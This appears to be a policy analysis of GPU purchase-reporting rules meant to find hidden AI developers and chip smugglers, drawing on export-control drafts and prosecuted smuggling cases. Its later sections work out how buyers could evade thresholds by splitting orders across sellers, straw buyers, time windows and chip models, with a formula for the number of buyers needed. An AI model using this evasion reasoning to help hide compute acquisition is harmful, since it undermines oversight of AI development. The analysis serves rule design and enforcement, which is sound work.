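An archive of GPU purchase reports would probably be most useful to investigators who already had a name to search for. Suppose customs officers seize smuggled servers and trace them to a small company in Texas. Investigators could search the archive for the company's other large orders, which sellers filled them and where the GPUs went. Searching for one of the delivery addresses might then turn up two more companies that had GPUs delivered to the same warehouse. Without the archive, investigators would have to ask sellers one by one, and they might not know which ones to ask.

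Police get the names they search for in cash reports from arrests, informants and victims. Officials looking for a secret AI developer would have fewer sources, because buying GPUs is usually legal and there may be no victim to complain. They would depend on export investigations, intelligence agencies and employees who come forward. If these sources produced few names, an archive of GPU purchase reports might get little use even if its records were excellent.

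The low use of CTRs is a poor guide to how often officials would look at GPU reports, because there would be far fewer of them and officials might be able to read them all. If the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had all been bought in orders of 100, there would have been 157,000 orders. Even if three companies in the supply chain had reported every order, the total would have been 471,000 reports over several years, about 2% of the CTRs that banks file in a single year. At ten minutes per report, 40 full-time employees could read them all in a year.

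Even reading every report would not reveal a buyer who kept each order below the threshold. If investigators suspected such a buyer for some other reason, they would find nothing in the archive and could easily conclude that the buyer had few GPUs. The archive would also show who bought the GPUs, but not who currently held them, unless later owners had to report resales.

The archive would be more useful if officials compared it with other evidence. If inspectors counted 5,000 GPUs in a company's data center and sellers had reported selling the company only 1,000, it would have to explain where it got the rest. It might have bought them secondhand or in small lots, or be housing them for somebody else. But inspectors would first need a reason to visit, and they would not find one in the archive if the company's reported purchases looked ordinary.

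## Setting a reporting threshold for GPU sales

An archive of GPU purchases would contain only the sales that sellers had to report, so its value depends on the threshold. For cash, the Treasury only had to pick an amount, because $10,000 is worth the same at every bank. GPUs vary widely in speed and price, so lawmakers would have to decide what sellers must count, how much they can sell before they have to report it, and which purchases they must add together.

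Suppose a US company wants to buy 1,000 H100-equivalents, preferably without the government knowing. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could repeat the training of Covenant-72B, the large model trained over the internet, in about two weeks. Training a model like GPT-4, which takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 19 months. The company could train models that few laboratories could have trained a few years earlier, though it couldn't compete with the largest developers.

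### Dollars, chips or computing power

The company could buy 1,000 H100s, which Nvidia designed for data centers, or a larger number of gaming cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, the fastest version of the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. The GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025, performs about 210 trillion. The company would therefore need about 4,700 gaming cards to match 1,000 H100s, or roughly 5,000 with some spares.

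| GPU | 16-bit training speed (trillion operations per second) | Number needed to equal 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (older data-center chip) | 312 | 3,170 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,000 |
| B200 (newer data-center chip) | 2,250 | 440 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 210 | 4,720 |

These ratios compare only arithmetic speed. A gaming card also has less memory than an H100 and slower connections to other cards, so 5,000 of them would be harder to use for one training run.

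A dollar threshold would be the easiest for sellers to apply, because every invoice shows a total. But buyers could get more computing power without triggering a report by choosing cheaper hardware. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, launched at $1,999. If sellers reported purchases above $1 million, a buyer could get 40 H100s unreported, or 500 RTX 5090s with the arithmetic speed of about 106 H100s.

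A dollar threshold would also become outdated. Inflation has made the cash threshold stricter, but one for GPUs would probably become looser because computing power tends to get cheaper. If its price halved twice, the $1 million that now buys 40 H100-equivalents would buy 160, and sellers would still not have to report the sale.

A threshold based on the number of chips avoids the problem of prices but ignores differences in performance. If the threshold were 100 chips, a buyer could acquire the equivalent of about 32 H100s in A100s, or about 230 in B200s, without being reported. Each new generation would therefore let buyers acquire more unreported computing power unless officials lowered the threshold.

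BIS, which runs US export controls, usually counts computing power instead. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A seller could look up each product's TPP and multiply it by the quantity sold.

TPP is also flawed because it is based on the chip's fastest mode. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, but it reaches that speed only by adding up results less precisely than developers usually do in training. By TPP, about 2,400 of these cards equal 1,000 H100s, half the number calculated from training speeds. This error is tolerable for a reporting rule because it makes sellers report gaming cards at smaller quantities.

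Officials would still have to decide whether to raise a computing-power threshold over time. A threshold meant to find developers near the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow, but one meant to find anyone who could train a model with a particular dangerous ability should stay the same or even fall, because better training methods let a developer do more with the same chips.

### The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

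The US government has already written quantity limits for AI chips, although only for exports. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted countries and for small quantities. Under the small-quantity exception, a company in most countries outside China and other arms-embargoed places could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a license.

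The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. For smaller shipments, even a single chip, the exporter still had to get a certificate from the buyer and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The certificate needed only a general description of the goods, so BIS might have learned who was buying in small lots but not how much they had bought.

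This rule added up purchases much more strictly than the cash rule does. A bank counts only the cash it handles itself, but the annual limit covered shipments to a buyer from all exporters worldwide. BIS also defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so three subsidiaries of one firm would have shared a single limit.

An exporter couldn't see what its competitors had sold, so it relied on buyers to certify that they hadn't already reached the limit and to tell BIS when they did. Buyers could do this from their own purchase records, but a dishonest one could sign a false certificate or buy through a company that nobody knew it was connected to. Burga thought the exception would probably become the weakest part of the controls because a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars.

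Applying the limit by calendar year created another gap. A company could have received 1,700 H100s in late December and another 1,700 in early January, or 3,400 within a few weeks. Under a rolling window, which covers any 12 consecutive months, the January delivery would have put the company over the limit.

BIS set different thresholds depending on where the buyer was based. For buyers in trusted countries such as Japan and Germany, the exporter had to send BIS the buyer's certificate only if the buyer's cumulative shipments reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. For some large data-center operators based elsewhere, BIS published a schedule of limits that rose from 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS intended these limits to keep the companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The small-quantity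 limit had no such schedule.

No company ever had to comply with these limits. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. BIS confirmed in the rescission notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it had never enforced the rule. The rule is therefore a useful example of drafting, but it provides no evidence about how buyers respond to a threshold.

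### Lowering the cap to 200

While the rule was still on the books, Burga proposed cutting the annual limit from 1,700 H100-equivalents to 200 for buyers from countries he considered likely routes for smuggling, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. These buyers could still receive up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as a way to check their location. He chose 200 because it matched the existing threshold for giving advance notice of a shipment.

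A smuggler who wanted 1,000 H100s would need only one company under the original limit, but five under Burga's. The extra companies would cost a few thousand dollars each, which is trivial next to $25 million worth of chips. But he would also have to invent five plausible businesses, each with an address and a reason to buy 200 GPUs, and any one of them might raise a seller's doubts. A lower limit would help mainly by giving sellers more chances to notice something suspicious, much as investigators say the CTR threshold does.

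However, lawmakers can set a reporting threshold much lower than a cap before it seriously harms honest buyers. If the cap is 200 chips, a company that needs 300 must apply for a license, and it might wait months or be refused. Under a reporting rule, the company would get its chips on time and the seller would file a form.

### Quantity tiers in 2026

In 2026 the Commerce Department considered another set of tiers for exports. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs would get a fairly simple review, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report by TrendForce, a market research firm. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in a single country, that country's government would have to take part in the approval. The department later withdrew the draft rule, which a US official said had never got past an early stage (Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule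 that would mandate investments*).

By training speed, 1,000 GB300s equal roughly 2,500 H100s, so the lowest tier would have covered more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's annual exception. Naming a particular product in the draft was also a problem, because officials would have needed a conversion table as soon as Nvidia released a successor.

BIS did adopt a limit in November 2026, but on the use of chips rather than their purchase. An exporter needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, US export controls had not previously stopped data centers from renting such computing power to customers in countries that could not import the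 chips without a license.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined total for "linked data centers", which are sites that share work and data over a network and operate as one. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100-equivalents to Chinese customers would exceed the limit, although neither would alone.

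Whether the machines work together is a better test than the date or the seller for catching someone who spreads GPUs over several buildings. The data center's operator can tell, but a seller usually can't when it takes an order, so this kind of aggregation rule would suit reports from owners better than reports from sellers.

### The closest proposal

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) drafted the rule closest to a GPU purchase report. They estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and argued that BIS lacked a clear picture of who had the chips.

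Their draft would make the owner of advanced chips notify BIS about transfers of "more than 100 items" over "any three-month period". The requirement would apply only if at least one party or place is foreign. It covers changes of location as well as ownership, so a company could have to report moving its own GPUs to another building. For each item, the owner would report the product name, the serial number, and the new owner's name and address. Officials could use the serial numbers to match records. The report would be due by the end of the month after the transfer.

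The proposal builds on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. Under BIS's *Part 743*, the chapter of the export regulations on special reports, exporters must report unlicensed exports of more than 100 such cameras to certain countries, with the recipients' names and any serial numbers. Chip factories must also report every quarter, under the same chapter, how many advanced chips they sold to some chip designers, with no minimum number. Grunewald and Fist's proposal would be new mainly because it would also cover resales between foreign owners after the first export.

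#### One buyer or all buyers

The draft doesn't specify whether the 100 items must go to a single buyer. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 60 GPUs to each of 50 companies within three months. If it counts each buyer separately, it reports none of the 3,000 GPUs, because no buyer received more than 100. If it counts all its sales together, it has to report them all, and BIS gets the names of all 50 companies.

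The wording fits the second reading better. It puts the duty on the previous owner and mentions a total number of items, but no total per recipient. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, explicitly limited how much exporters could send to "a single ultimate consignee", meaning one final owner.

If the threshold applied to a seller's total sales to all buyers, a big distributor would have to report even the sale of a single GPU, so splitting an order there among several shell companies would not avoid reporting. Only small sellers would be exempt, and a buyer could still get up to 100 GPUs every three months from each reseller that sold no more than that in total. The database would also include honest small customers of large distributors, such as a university that bought two cards.

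Counting each buyer's purchases separately would produce far fewer reports than counting a seller's total sales, and most would concern purchases large enough to be of interest. But buyers could avoid being reported by splitting a purchase among several people, as they can with the bank threshold. If the aim is to find hidden buyers, counting a seller's total seems better for expensive data-center chips, which have relatively few buyers. It would work poorly for gaming cards, because any large shop would have to report nearly every customer.

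#### Other gaps in the wording

The deadline for reporting a transfer can pass before the three-month total exceeds the threshold. If a distributor transfers 40 GPUs in January, 40 in February and 40 in March, it passes 100 only in March, but the January transfer had to be reported by the end of February. BIS could fix this by setting the deadline based on the day the total passes 100.

A bigger problem is that the word "item" is ambiguous. The draft applies to items in category 4A090 of the US export control list, which BIS describes as computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain advanced chips. An item could be a single graphics card or a server with eight GPUs. If a seller counted servers, it could transfer 100 of them without a report, and their 800 GPUs would nearly supply the company that wants 1,000. The draft also doesn't name category 3A090, which covers bare chips.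 A threshold in TPP would avoid these problems.

Most gaming cards would fall outside the draft because their performance is too low. The export rules generally leave out chips with a TPP below 4,800 unless their makers design or market them for data centers. A few of the fastest gaming cards, including the RTX 5090, exceed 4,800. A foreign dealer who resold 101 of these cards might have to report, while one who sold thousands of slightly slower cards would not.

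A threshold of 100 GPUs per quarter is low enough to catch the largest smuggling orders journalists have described, such as one for servers with 2,400 H100s. It would be less reliable against smaller dealers. Grunewald and Fist estimate from news reports that the average Chinese vendor of restricted GPUs sells about 200 a year, or 50 a quarter, so smugglers could supply such a vendor without transferring more than 100 in any quarter. These figures cover only smuggling, so they don't show what threshold would separate suspicious orders from ordinary ones.

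The US company in the example would not appear in the reports if it bought from a US seller and kept the chips in the United States. The draft also doesn't define "foreign entity", so the reports might miss a US shell company that secretly buys for someone in China.

### Who files, and who is exempt

Grunewald and Fist would have the seller file the report because it owns the chips before the transfer. They expect small sellers to file by hand and large ones to automate the reports, since large sellers probably track most of the information already. Under their proposal, BIS could add sellers who don't file to its list of restricted companies and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. This might work well for data-center chips, which nearly all come from a few designers. A shop that sells gaming cards is harder to cut off because it can buy from many wholesalers.

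Requiring the buyer to file would cover purchases from several sellers, since only the buyer knows about all of them. But a buyer who wants to stay hidden won't file. Lawmakers could require both the buyer and the seller to report, as the Diffusion Rule did at its upper limit. If a seller reported selling 500 GPUs to a company that had reported nothing, officials would have a reason to ask questions. For this check to work, sellers would have to report at a lower threshold than buyers, or report every sale.

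Lawmakers may be tempted to exempt cloud companies because they would produce many of the reports, but an exemption would be risky because it would hide purchases by any cloud company that smuggles chips. In estimating the scale of smuggling, Grunewald and Fist considered cloud companies in Southeast Asia that order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and secretly pass on at least 40% of them. They found less evidence for this route than for smuggling through small shell companies, and gave it only about a one-in-five chance of having been a major route in 2024.

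For large customers, a simpler report would be better than an exemption. A seller could send one quarterly list of its deliveries to each such customer, as chip factories already do for chip designers. The seller would not have to file a form for each shipment or carry out the yearly checks that discourage banks from using exemptions.

### A trigger based on the buyer

A rule can also require reports based on who is buying, regardless of quantity. FinCEN's 2024 rule on home sales took this approach. It called for a report, whatever the price, when a company or trust acquired a home without a mortgage from a lender that already had to check for money laundering. The business handling the closing would usually file the report, which would name the people who ultimately owned or controlled the buyer.

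Because the rule has no minimum price, a buyer gains nothing by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. The rule also focuses on buyers who can hide behind a legal entity and whom no bank has examined. Title companies sued in Texas and Florida to overturn it, arguing that FinCEN had exceeded its powers. The rule is therefore better evidence of how to design a reporting trigger than of FinCEN's authority to impose one.

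The same trigger would be too broad for data-center GPUs. A company buying a home stands out because most people buy homes in their own names, but nearly all buyers of eight-GPU servers are companies. A GPU rule would need a narrower trigger, such as a purchase by a company that won't identify its owners. A company's age would be a poor test, as it is in BIS's warning signs, because a buyer who planned ahead could purchase an old company with a clean record.

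BIS adopted a trigger of this kind for exports in its November 2026 rule. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, in which case the seller must meet reporting requirements instead. A sale to a US company's data center in Malaysia therefore triggers a report because of both the buyer's nationality and the chips' location.

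For domestic sales, the best rule might be for sellers to report every server sold to a buyer that won't name its owners, and to report sales to other buyers only above a set amount of computing power. A buyer who wanted to stay hidden would then have to find someone willing to be named as a front, which is harder than keeping an order small.

### Legal authority over domestic sales

BIS could probably adopt the CNAS proposal without a new law, as Grunewald and Fist argue, because export law already covers the movement of controlled goods to and between foreign countries. Export law doesn't clearly cover a sale by a Texas dealer to a Texas buyer who keeps the goods in the state. BIS can punish the dealer for knowingly helping with an illegal export, but that power is much narrower than a power to require reports on every large domestic sale.

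The Bank Secrecy Act is not an obvious alternative. Its definition of a financial institution includes dealers in jewels and sellers of cars, boats and airplanes, but not computer sellers. The Treasury can add businesses whose activities resemble those of businesses already listed, or whose cash transactions would be highly useful to investigators. Neither description fits a GPU distributor whose customers pay by bank transfer. Form 8300 applies to any shop, but only to cash payments.

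A third law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, came closer. It deals with industrial capacity for national defense, and President Biden used it in October 2023 to demand reports from AI companies. His Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center to report its location and computing power to the government. At 16-bit speed, that threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times what the company in the example wants. The order also put the duty to report on the owner, not the seller.

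President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished a regulation to make the reports permanent. Critics had objected that Congress meant the act's survey power for studying defense suppliers, not for continuing supervision of an industry. Requiring thousands of shops to report their customers would stretch that power further. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to make a domestic GPU purchase report legally secure, and that law could also ban splitting orders to avoid reporting.

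### Two rules for the same buyer

Two illustrative rules for sales within the United States show the effect of a threshold. Under both, each seller adds up only its own sales to each buyer. Under Rule A, which takes its number from the CNAS draft, a seller reports any buyer who gets more than 100 data-center chips in any three months. Under Rule B, a seller reports any buyer who gets more than eight consumer cards in any month. Nobody has proposed Rule B, which is deliberately strict and meant for ordinary shops.

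If the company placed a single order for 1,000 H100s or 5,000 gaming cards, the seller would have to report it under one rule or the other. If it instead stayed within the threshold and used only one seller, it could buy 100 H100s every three months and have all 1,000 after 27 months. With newer B200s, it would need only 440 chips and could finish in a year. Buying 5,000 gaming cards at eight a month would take 52 years, so it would look for more sellers.

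Rule B is therefore much stricter. In three months, a buyer could get 100 H100s from one seller without being reported under Rule A, but only 24 gaming cards, equal to about five H100s, under Rule B. Many more innocent people would also end up in the reports under Rule B.

No public count of GPU buyers by order size appears to exist, so any estimate of how many buyers would be reported depends on assumptions. For Rule A, suppose US buyers take a million data-center chips in a quarter and 90% go to 30 very large companies. At most 990 other buyers could exceed the threshold, because each would need at least 101 of the remaining 100,000 chips. The real number would be lower, since some buyers take fewer than 101 and others take several hundred. A reasonable guess is a few hundred reported buyers per quarter, mostly cloud companies, AI developers, universities and large firms such as banks.

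For Rule B, suppose US buyers buy a million gaming cards a month, and 5% of these go to customers who buy more than eight. If those customers bought 20 cards each on average, sellers would file 2,500 reports a month, or about 30,000 a year. If the share were 20%, they would file 120,000 a year. Many of the reports would be about repeat customers such as computer builders, animation studios and repair shops, who would be reported month after month.

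Officials could handle either number of reports, but telling buyers apart is harder. An unknown company with 1,000 H100s would stand out among a few hundred buyers of data-center chips, and an official could telephone each unfamiliar buyer. A front that ordered 20 gaming cards would look like any other computer builder among the thousands of small businesses that buy them.

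## How GPU purchases could be split among sellers and straw buyers

The company that wants 1,000 H100s, or about 5,000 gaming cards instead, could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its purchases over time or among sellers, straw buyers or products. A rule needs a separate provision against each method, and the US rules for cash deal well with only some of them.

### Four ways to divide a purchase

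The aggregation window determines how much a buyer gains by waiting. Rule B's limit is eight gaming cards a month, so a customer could buy 96 a year from one shop without a report. If the same limit covered a full year, the shop would have to report that customer at the ninth card, but it would also have to report a repair business that bought one card a month.

Pooling sellers' records can reveal purchases split among them. If a customer buys eight cards from each of five shops in a month, no shop has anything to report, but their combined records show 40 cards.

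Pooling records doesn't help much against straw buyers, because each one appears under a different name. Under the cash rule, banks must add together transactions they know to be on behalf of the same person. A GPU rule could require sellers to do the same and buyers to state whom they are buying for. Since a straw buyer can lie, officials would still have to look for links between buyers, such as a shared delivery address.

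To count purchases of different GPU models together, a rule has to convert them to a common unit before adding them up. If it instead set a separate limit of 100 for each model, a buyer could get 100 A100s, 100 H100s and 100 B200s without a report. Together, those chips could train models about as fast as 360 H100s.

Sellers would also have to count GPUs inside larger orders. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese contracts often include restricted GPUs among many other products. In one tender, not yet awarded, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800 data-center GPUs and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. A rule that counted the two types separately would understate the size of such an order, though nothing suggests that the university combined them to avoid a quantity limit.

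### How many buyers it would take

The smallest number of buyers who could collect the GPUs without a report is

buyers needed = N ÷ (K × s × w), rounded up.

N is the number of GPUs wanted, and K is the most one buyer can get from one seller in one window without a report. The number of sellers is s, counting any group that pools its records as one seller, and the number of windows in the period is w.

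If the company took a year and sellers pooled their records, it would need 53 buyers under Rule B (5,000 ÷ (8 × 1 × 12) = 52.1, rounded up). With five sellers that didn't pool their records, it would need only 11.

Under Rule A, with its limit of 100 data-center chips in three months, the company would need three buyers if sellers pooled their records. If they didn't, it could buy all 1,000 chips in its own name, without a straw buyer, by ordering 100 from each of five sellers in one quarter and doing the same in the next.

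Pooling the records makes much less difference under Rule A because the threshold is already a tenth of what the company wants. Lengthening the window to a year as well would raise the number of buyers from three to ten. Under Rule B, the same change would raise it from 53 to 625, but would also put many more ordinary customers in the reports.

All these numbers are minimums, reached only if every buyer gets the full amount from every seller in every window, which is unlikely when GPUs are scarce.

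### The chance that somebody notices

Each extra buyer adds another chance of arousing suspicion. If each buyer has probability p of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n buyers is noticed is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 2% only as an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

| Rule | Sellers' records | Buyers needed in a year | Chance that somebody notices at least one |
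|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 data-center chips per three months | Pooled | 3 | 6% |
| A | Five sellers, not pooled | 1 | 2% |
| B: eight gaming cards per month | Pooled | 53 | 66% |
| B | Five sellers, not pooled | 11 | 20% |

The difference between 66% and 20% depends on the assumption that the chance of suspicion rises with the number of buyers, not the number of orders. At eight cards per order, the company has to place 625 orders whether it uses 11 buyers or 53. If each order had a 0.1% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance of at least one arousing suspicion would be about 46% in both cases. Pooled records would then add to the company's work without making sellers more likely to become suspicious.

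The chances of finding each buyer are also probably not independent, because straw buyers who work for the same company are likely to share an organizer, a source of money and a place to send the GPUs. In the extreme case, finding one buyer would lead investigators to all 53 and expose the whole purchase, but the chance of finding anyone would be 2% instead of 66%. On average, investigators would find about one buyer either way.

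The number of buyers may also affect p. An organizer might trust 11 business partners, but would probably have to recruit strangers to reach 53. Any of them could be careless, quarrel over money or go to the police.

A US criminal case shows how linked purchases can come to light together. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS agent, describes a May 2025 interview with a representative of a logistics company that had handled GPUs bought by a Houston firm. The representative told agents about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. An invoice there named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, while shipping documents for other goods named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. Agents detained equipment worth about $30.3 million.

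Noticing a buyer is useful only if someone follows up. If sellers reported half of the buyers they noticed, and officials traced half of those reports to the organizer, the chance of finding the organizer would be about 23% with 53 buyers and 5% with 11.

A refusal by one seller does not stop a buyer from trying another. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers failed its customer checks and received no GPUs from it. Prosecutors allege that the group also planned to obtain servers from a California hardware company. Nvidia's refusal could protect that company only if Nvidia or the government warned it.

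Inspections can also fail. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), one smuggler told journalists that an order for some 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Grunewald and Fist write that the GPUs spent several weeks in a rented Malaysian data center and then went to China. Someone would have had to check again later to discover that they were gone.

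### Splitting GPUs and splitting cash

Once couriers have deposited cash in small sums or turned it into cashier's checks, the owner can easily combine the money in one account without anyone carrying it there. But GPUs have to be physically delivered, and they are useful for training only if someone gathers them in one place or connects them over a network.

The GPUs also need power. The H200 boards that agents found in New Jersey carried GPUs rated at 700 watts each, so 1,000 of these chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so 5,000 would draw up to about 2.9 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,400 average American homes. These figures exclude cooling and the rest of the servers. A utility would know about a load of that size but might not find it suspicious, because many factories use as much.

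Gaming cards also require much more assembly. A thousand H100s would usually arrive in 125 finished servers. With gaming cards, at eight per machine, the company would have to build 625 machines, each with its own processor, memory and power supplies. Buying those parts would create further records.

The newest data-center chips often come in even larger units. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes 32 racks in Indonesia, or about 72 GPUs per rack. Under Rule A, a buyer could get one such rack per quarter without a report, but a second would bring the total to 144 GPUs and require one. The startup rented computing power from the racks' Indonesian owner instead of buying them, so a purchase report would name only the owner.

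Shortages can limit purchases more than the reporting rule does. Shops often limit how many popular gaming cards each customer can buy. If each of five shops sold a customer at most two cards a month, and the shops didn't pool their records, the company would need 42 buyers under Rule B instead of 11. Data-center chips can also be scarce, and a supplier is likely to serve its established customers first.

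When chips of different speeds share the work equally, the faster ones wait for the slower ones. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, and the volunteer network that trained a model in July 2026 used a mixture of machines. But dividing the work this way takes skill that a courier who splits cash doesn't need. Low-communication training would let the company leave the GPUs at several sites, but it would have to find space and power at each one, and training would be slower.

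Warranties are a smaller problem. A manufacturer usually asks for proof of purchase, so the company would have to get it from the straw buyer whenever a card failed. If 3% of 5,000 cards failed in a year, the company could instead buy 150 replacements at the launch price of $1,999 each. That would cost about $300,000, or 3% of what it paid for all the cards.

At $3,000 each, 53 shell companies would add only $159,000 to the $10 million cost of the cards. Finding people to run the companies and handle the deliveries would probably be harder than covering that cost.

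A determined group could still place 625 orders. The Los Angeles cash couriers convicted in 1985 would have needed at least 910 transactions. But GPU buyers would also have to receive, store and assemble thousands of bulky parts.

### Estimates of smuggling in small lots

Chip smuggling is the closest available test of these arguments. People who smuggle GPUs into China have a strong reason to hide, and researchers have estimated how many chips they obtain.

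Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024 is based mainly on a route in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers outside China. They gave a 75% chance that this was the only major route that year. They estimated its size by multiplying the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each dealer sold.

The published estimate is based on an assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month, which gives about 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median.

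The result depends heavily on the larger dealers. News reports suggested that dealers sold an average of 200 chips a year each, which would come to 15,000 for 75 dealers. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because some reported deals involved thousands of chips. A dealer that sells 130 chips a month needs 390 a quarter, which would exceed Rule A's threshold if one shell company bought them all from one seller. The model doesn't include how many shell companies or sellers supplied each dealer, so it is weak evidence that individual purchases were small.

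Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. Because many were newer models, this equals about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on sales in China with one based on known cases of diversion. For the second, it guessed the share of smuggling that had been discovered, using a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

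The known cases vary widely in size. Epoch AI's table lists 12, covering about 157,000 chips that smugglers allegedly diverted or are missing. Two cases account for about 130,000 of those chips, while the two smallest involved 60 and six chips. This may partly reflect which cases investigators and journalists find. A missing shipment of 10,000 servers attracts more attention than a missing graphics card, so smaller purchases may make up a larger share of undiscovered smuggling than of the known cases.

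*Covert Compute*, a September C4ADS report (Kondi, 2026), offers more evidence of small transactions. Kondi used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

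Other recorded purchases by Chinese buyers were of similar size. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen and found 374 organizations involved in acquiring GPUs. These included military units and universities as well as shell companies and dealers, so the figure is not a count of straw buyers.

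However, the universities were at the end of the supply chain. A smuggler could buy 2,000 chips in one order, take them to China and sell them four or eight at a time. A GPU purchase report in the United States would record the original order, so the size of that order matters more for setting a threshold than the size of the universities' purchases.

Kondi also examined Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer that senators asked Jensen Huang about. News organizations reported that it imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. The size of these imports doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled the hardware. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI listed the remaining 50,000 as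 possibly diverted, but its model included the possibility that none were.

### What prosecutors have proved and alleged

In the clearest US case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 GPUs that are believed to have reached China.

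Fox's complaint describes a Houston company, apparently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a single US technology company in about eight months. Even at $40,000 each, that would be 1,500 GPUs, so at least one three-month period must have included hundreds. The seller would almost certainly have had to report the company under Rule A.

The complaint charges a different person, the chief executive of a Virginia IT company, with conspiring to break export rules. Its claims about him are allegations. Fox writes that members of the network obtained GPUs through straw purchasers and intermediaries, gave false information about the customers, and sent the goods to several US warehouses. Of the cases, this one most resembles the splitting that a threshold might encourage.

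Some lots in the complaint would have been small enough to avoid a report under Rule A, including the Australian company's purchase of 100 H200s and a Singapore company's purchase of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, from the Massachusetts retailer. A cooperating employee of the Virginia company told agents where the 85 GPUs were. The buyers can't have chosen these quantities to stay below a reporting threshold, because the United States had no such threshold.

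The New Jersey warehouse contained 91 H200 boards with eight GPUs each. Under the notification rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted, a seller that counted boards could have supplied all 728 GPUs without passing 100 items. The draft also doesn't name the export control categories that covered the 85 A100s and some of the servers.

In another case, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using Janford Realtor, a Florida company, as a front. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the company never took part in a real estate transaction. The indictment alleges that the group sent 400 A100s to China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more exports, which involved 50 H200s and ten computers containing H100s. At least one of the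 first two exports must have included 200 or more GPUs, though the group may have bought them in smaller lots.

The largest alleged scheme relied on one buyer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over servers that a Southeast Asian company bought from a US manufacturer, which Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be the final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to make inspectors think the real servers were still there.

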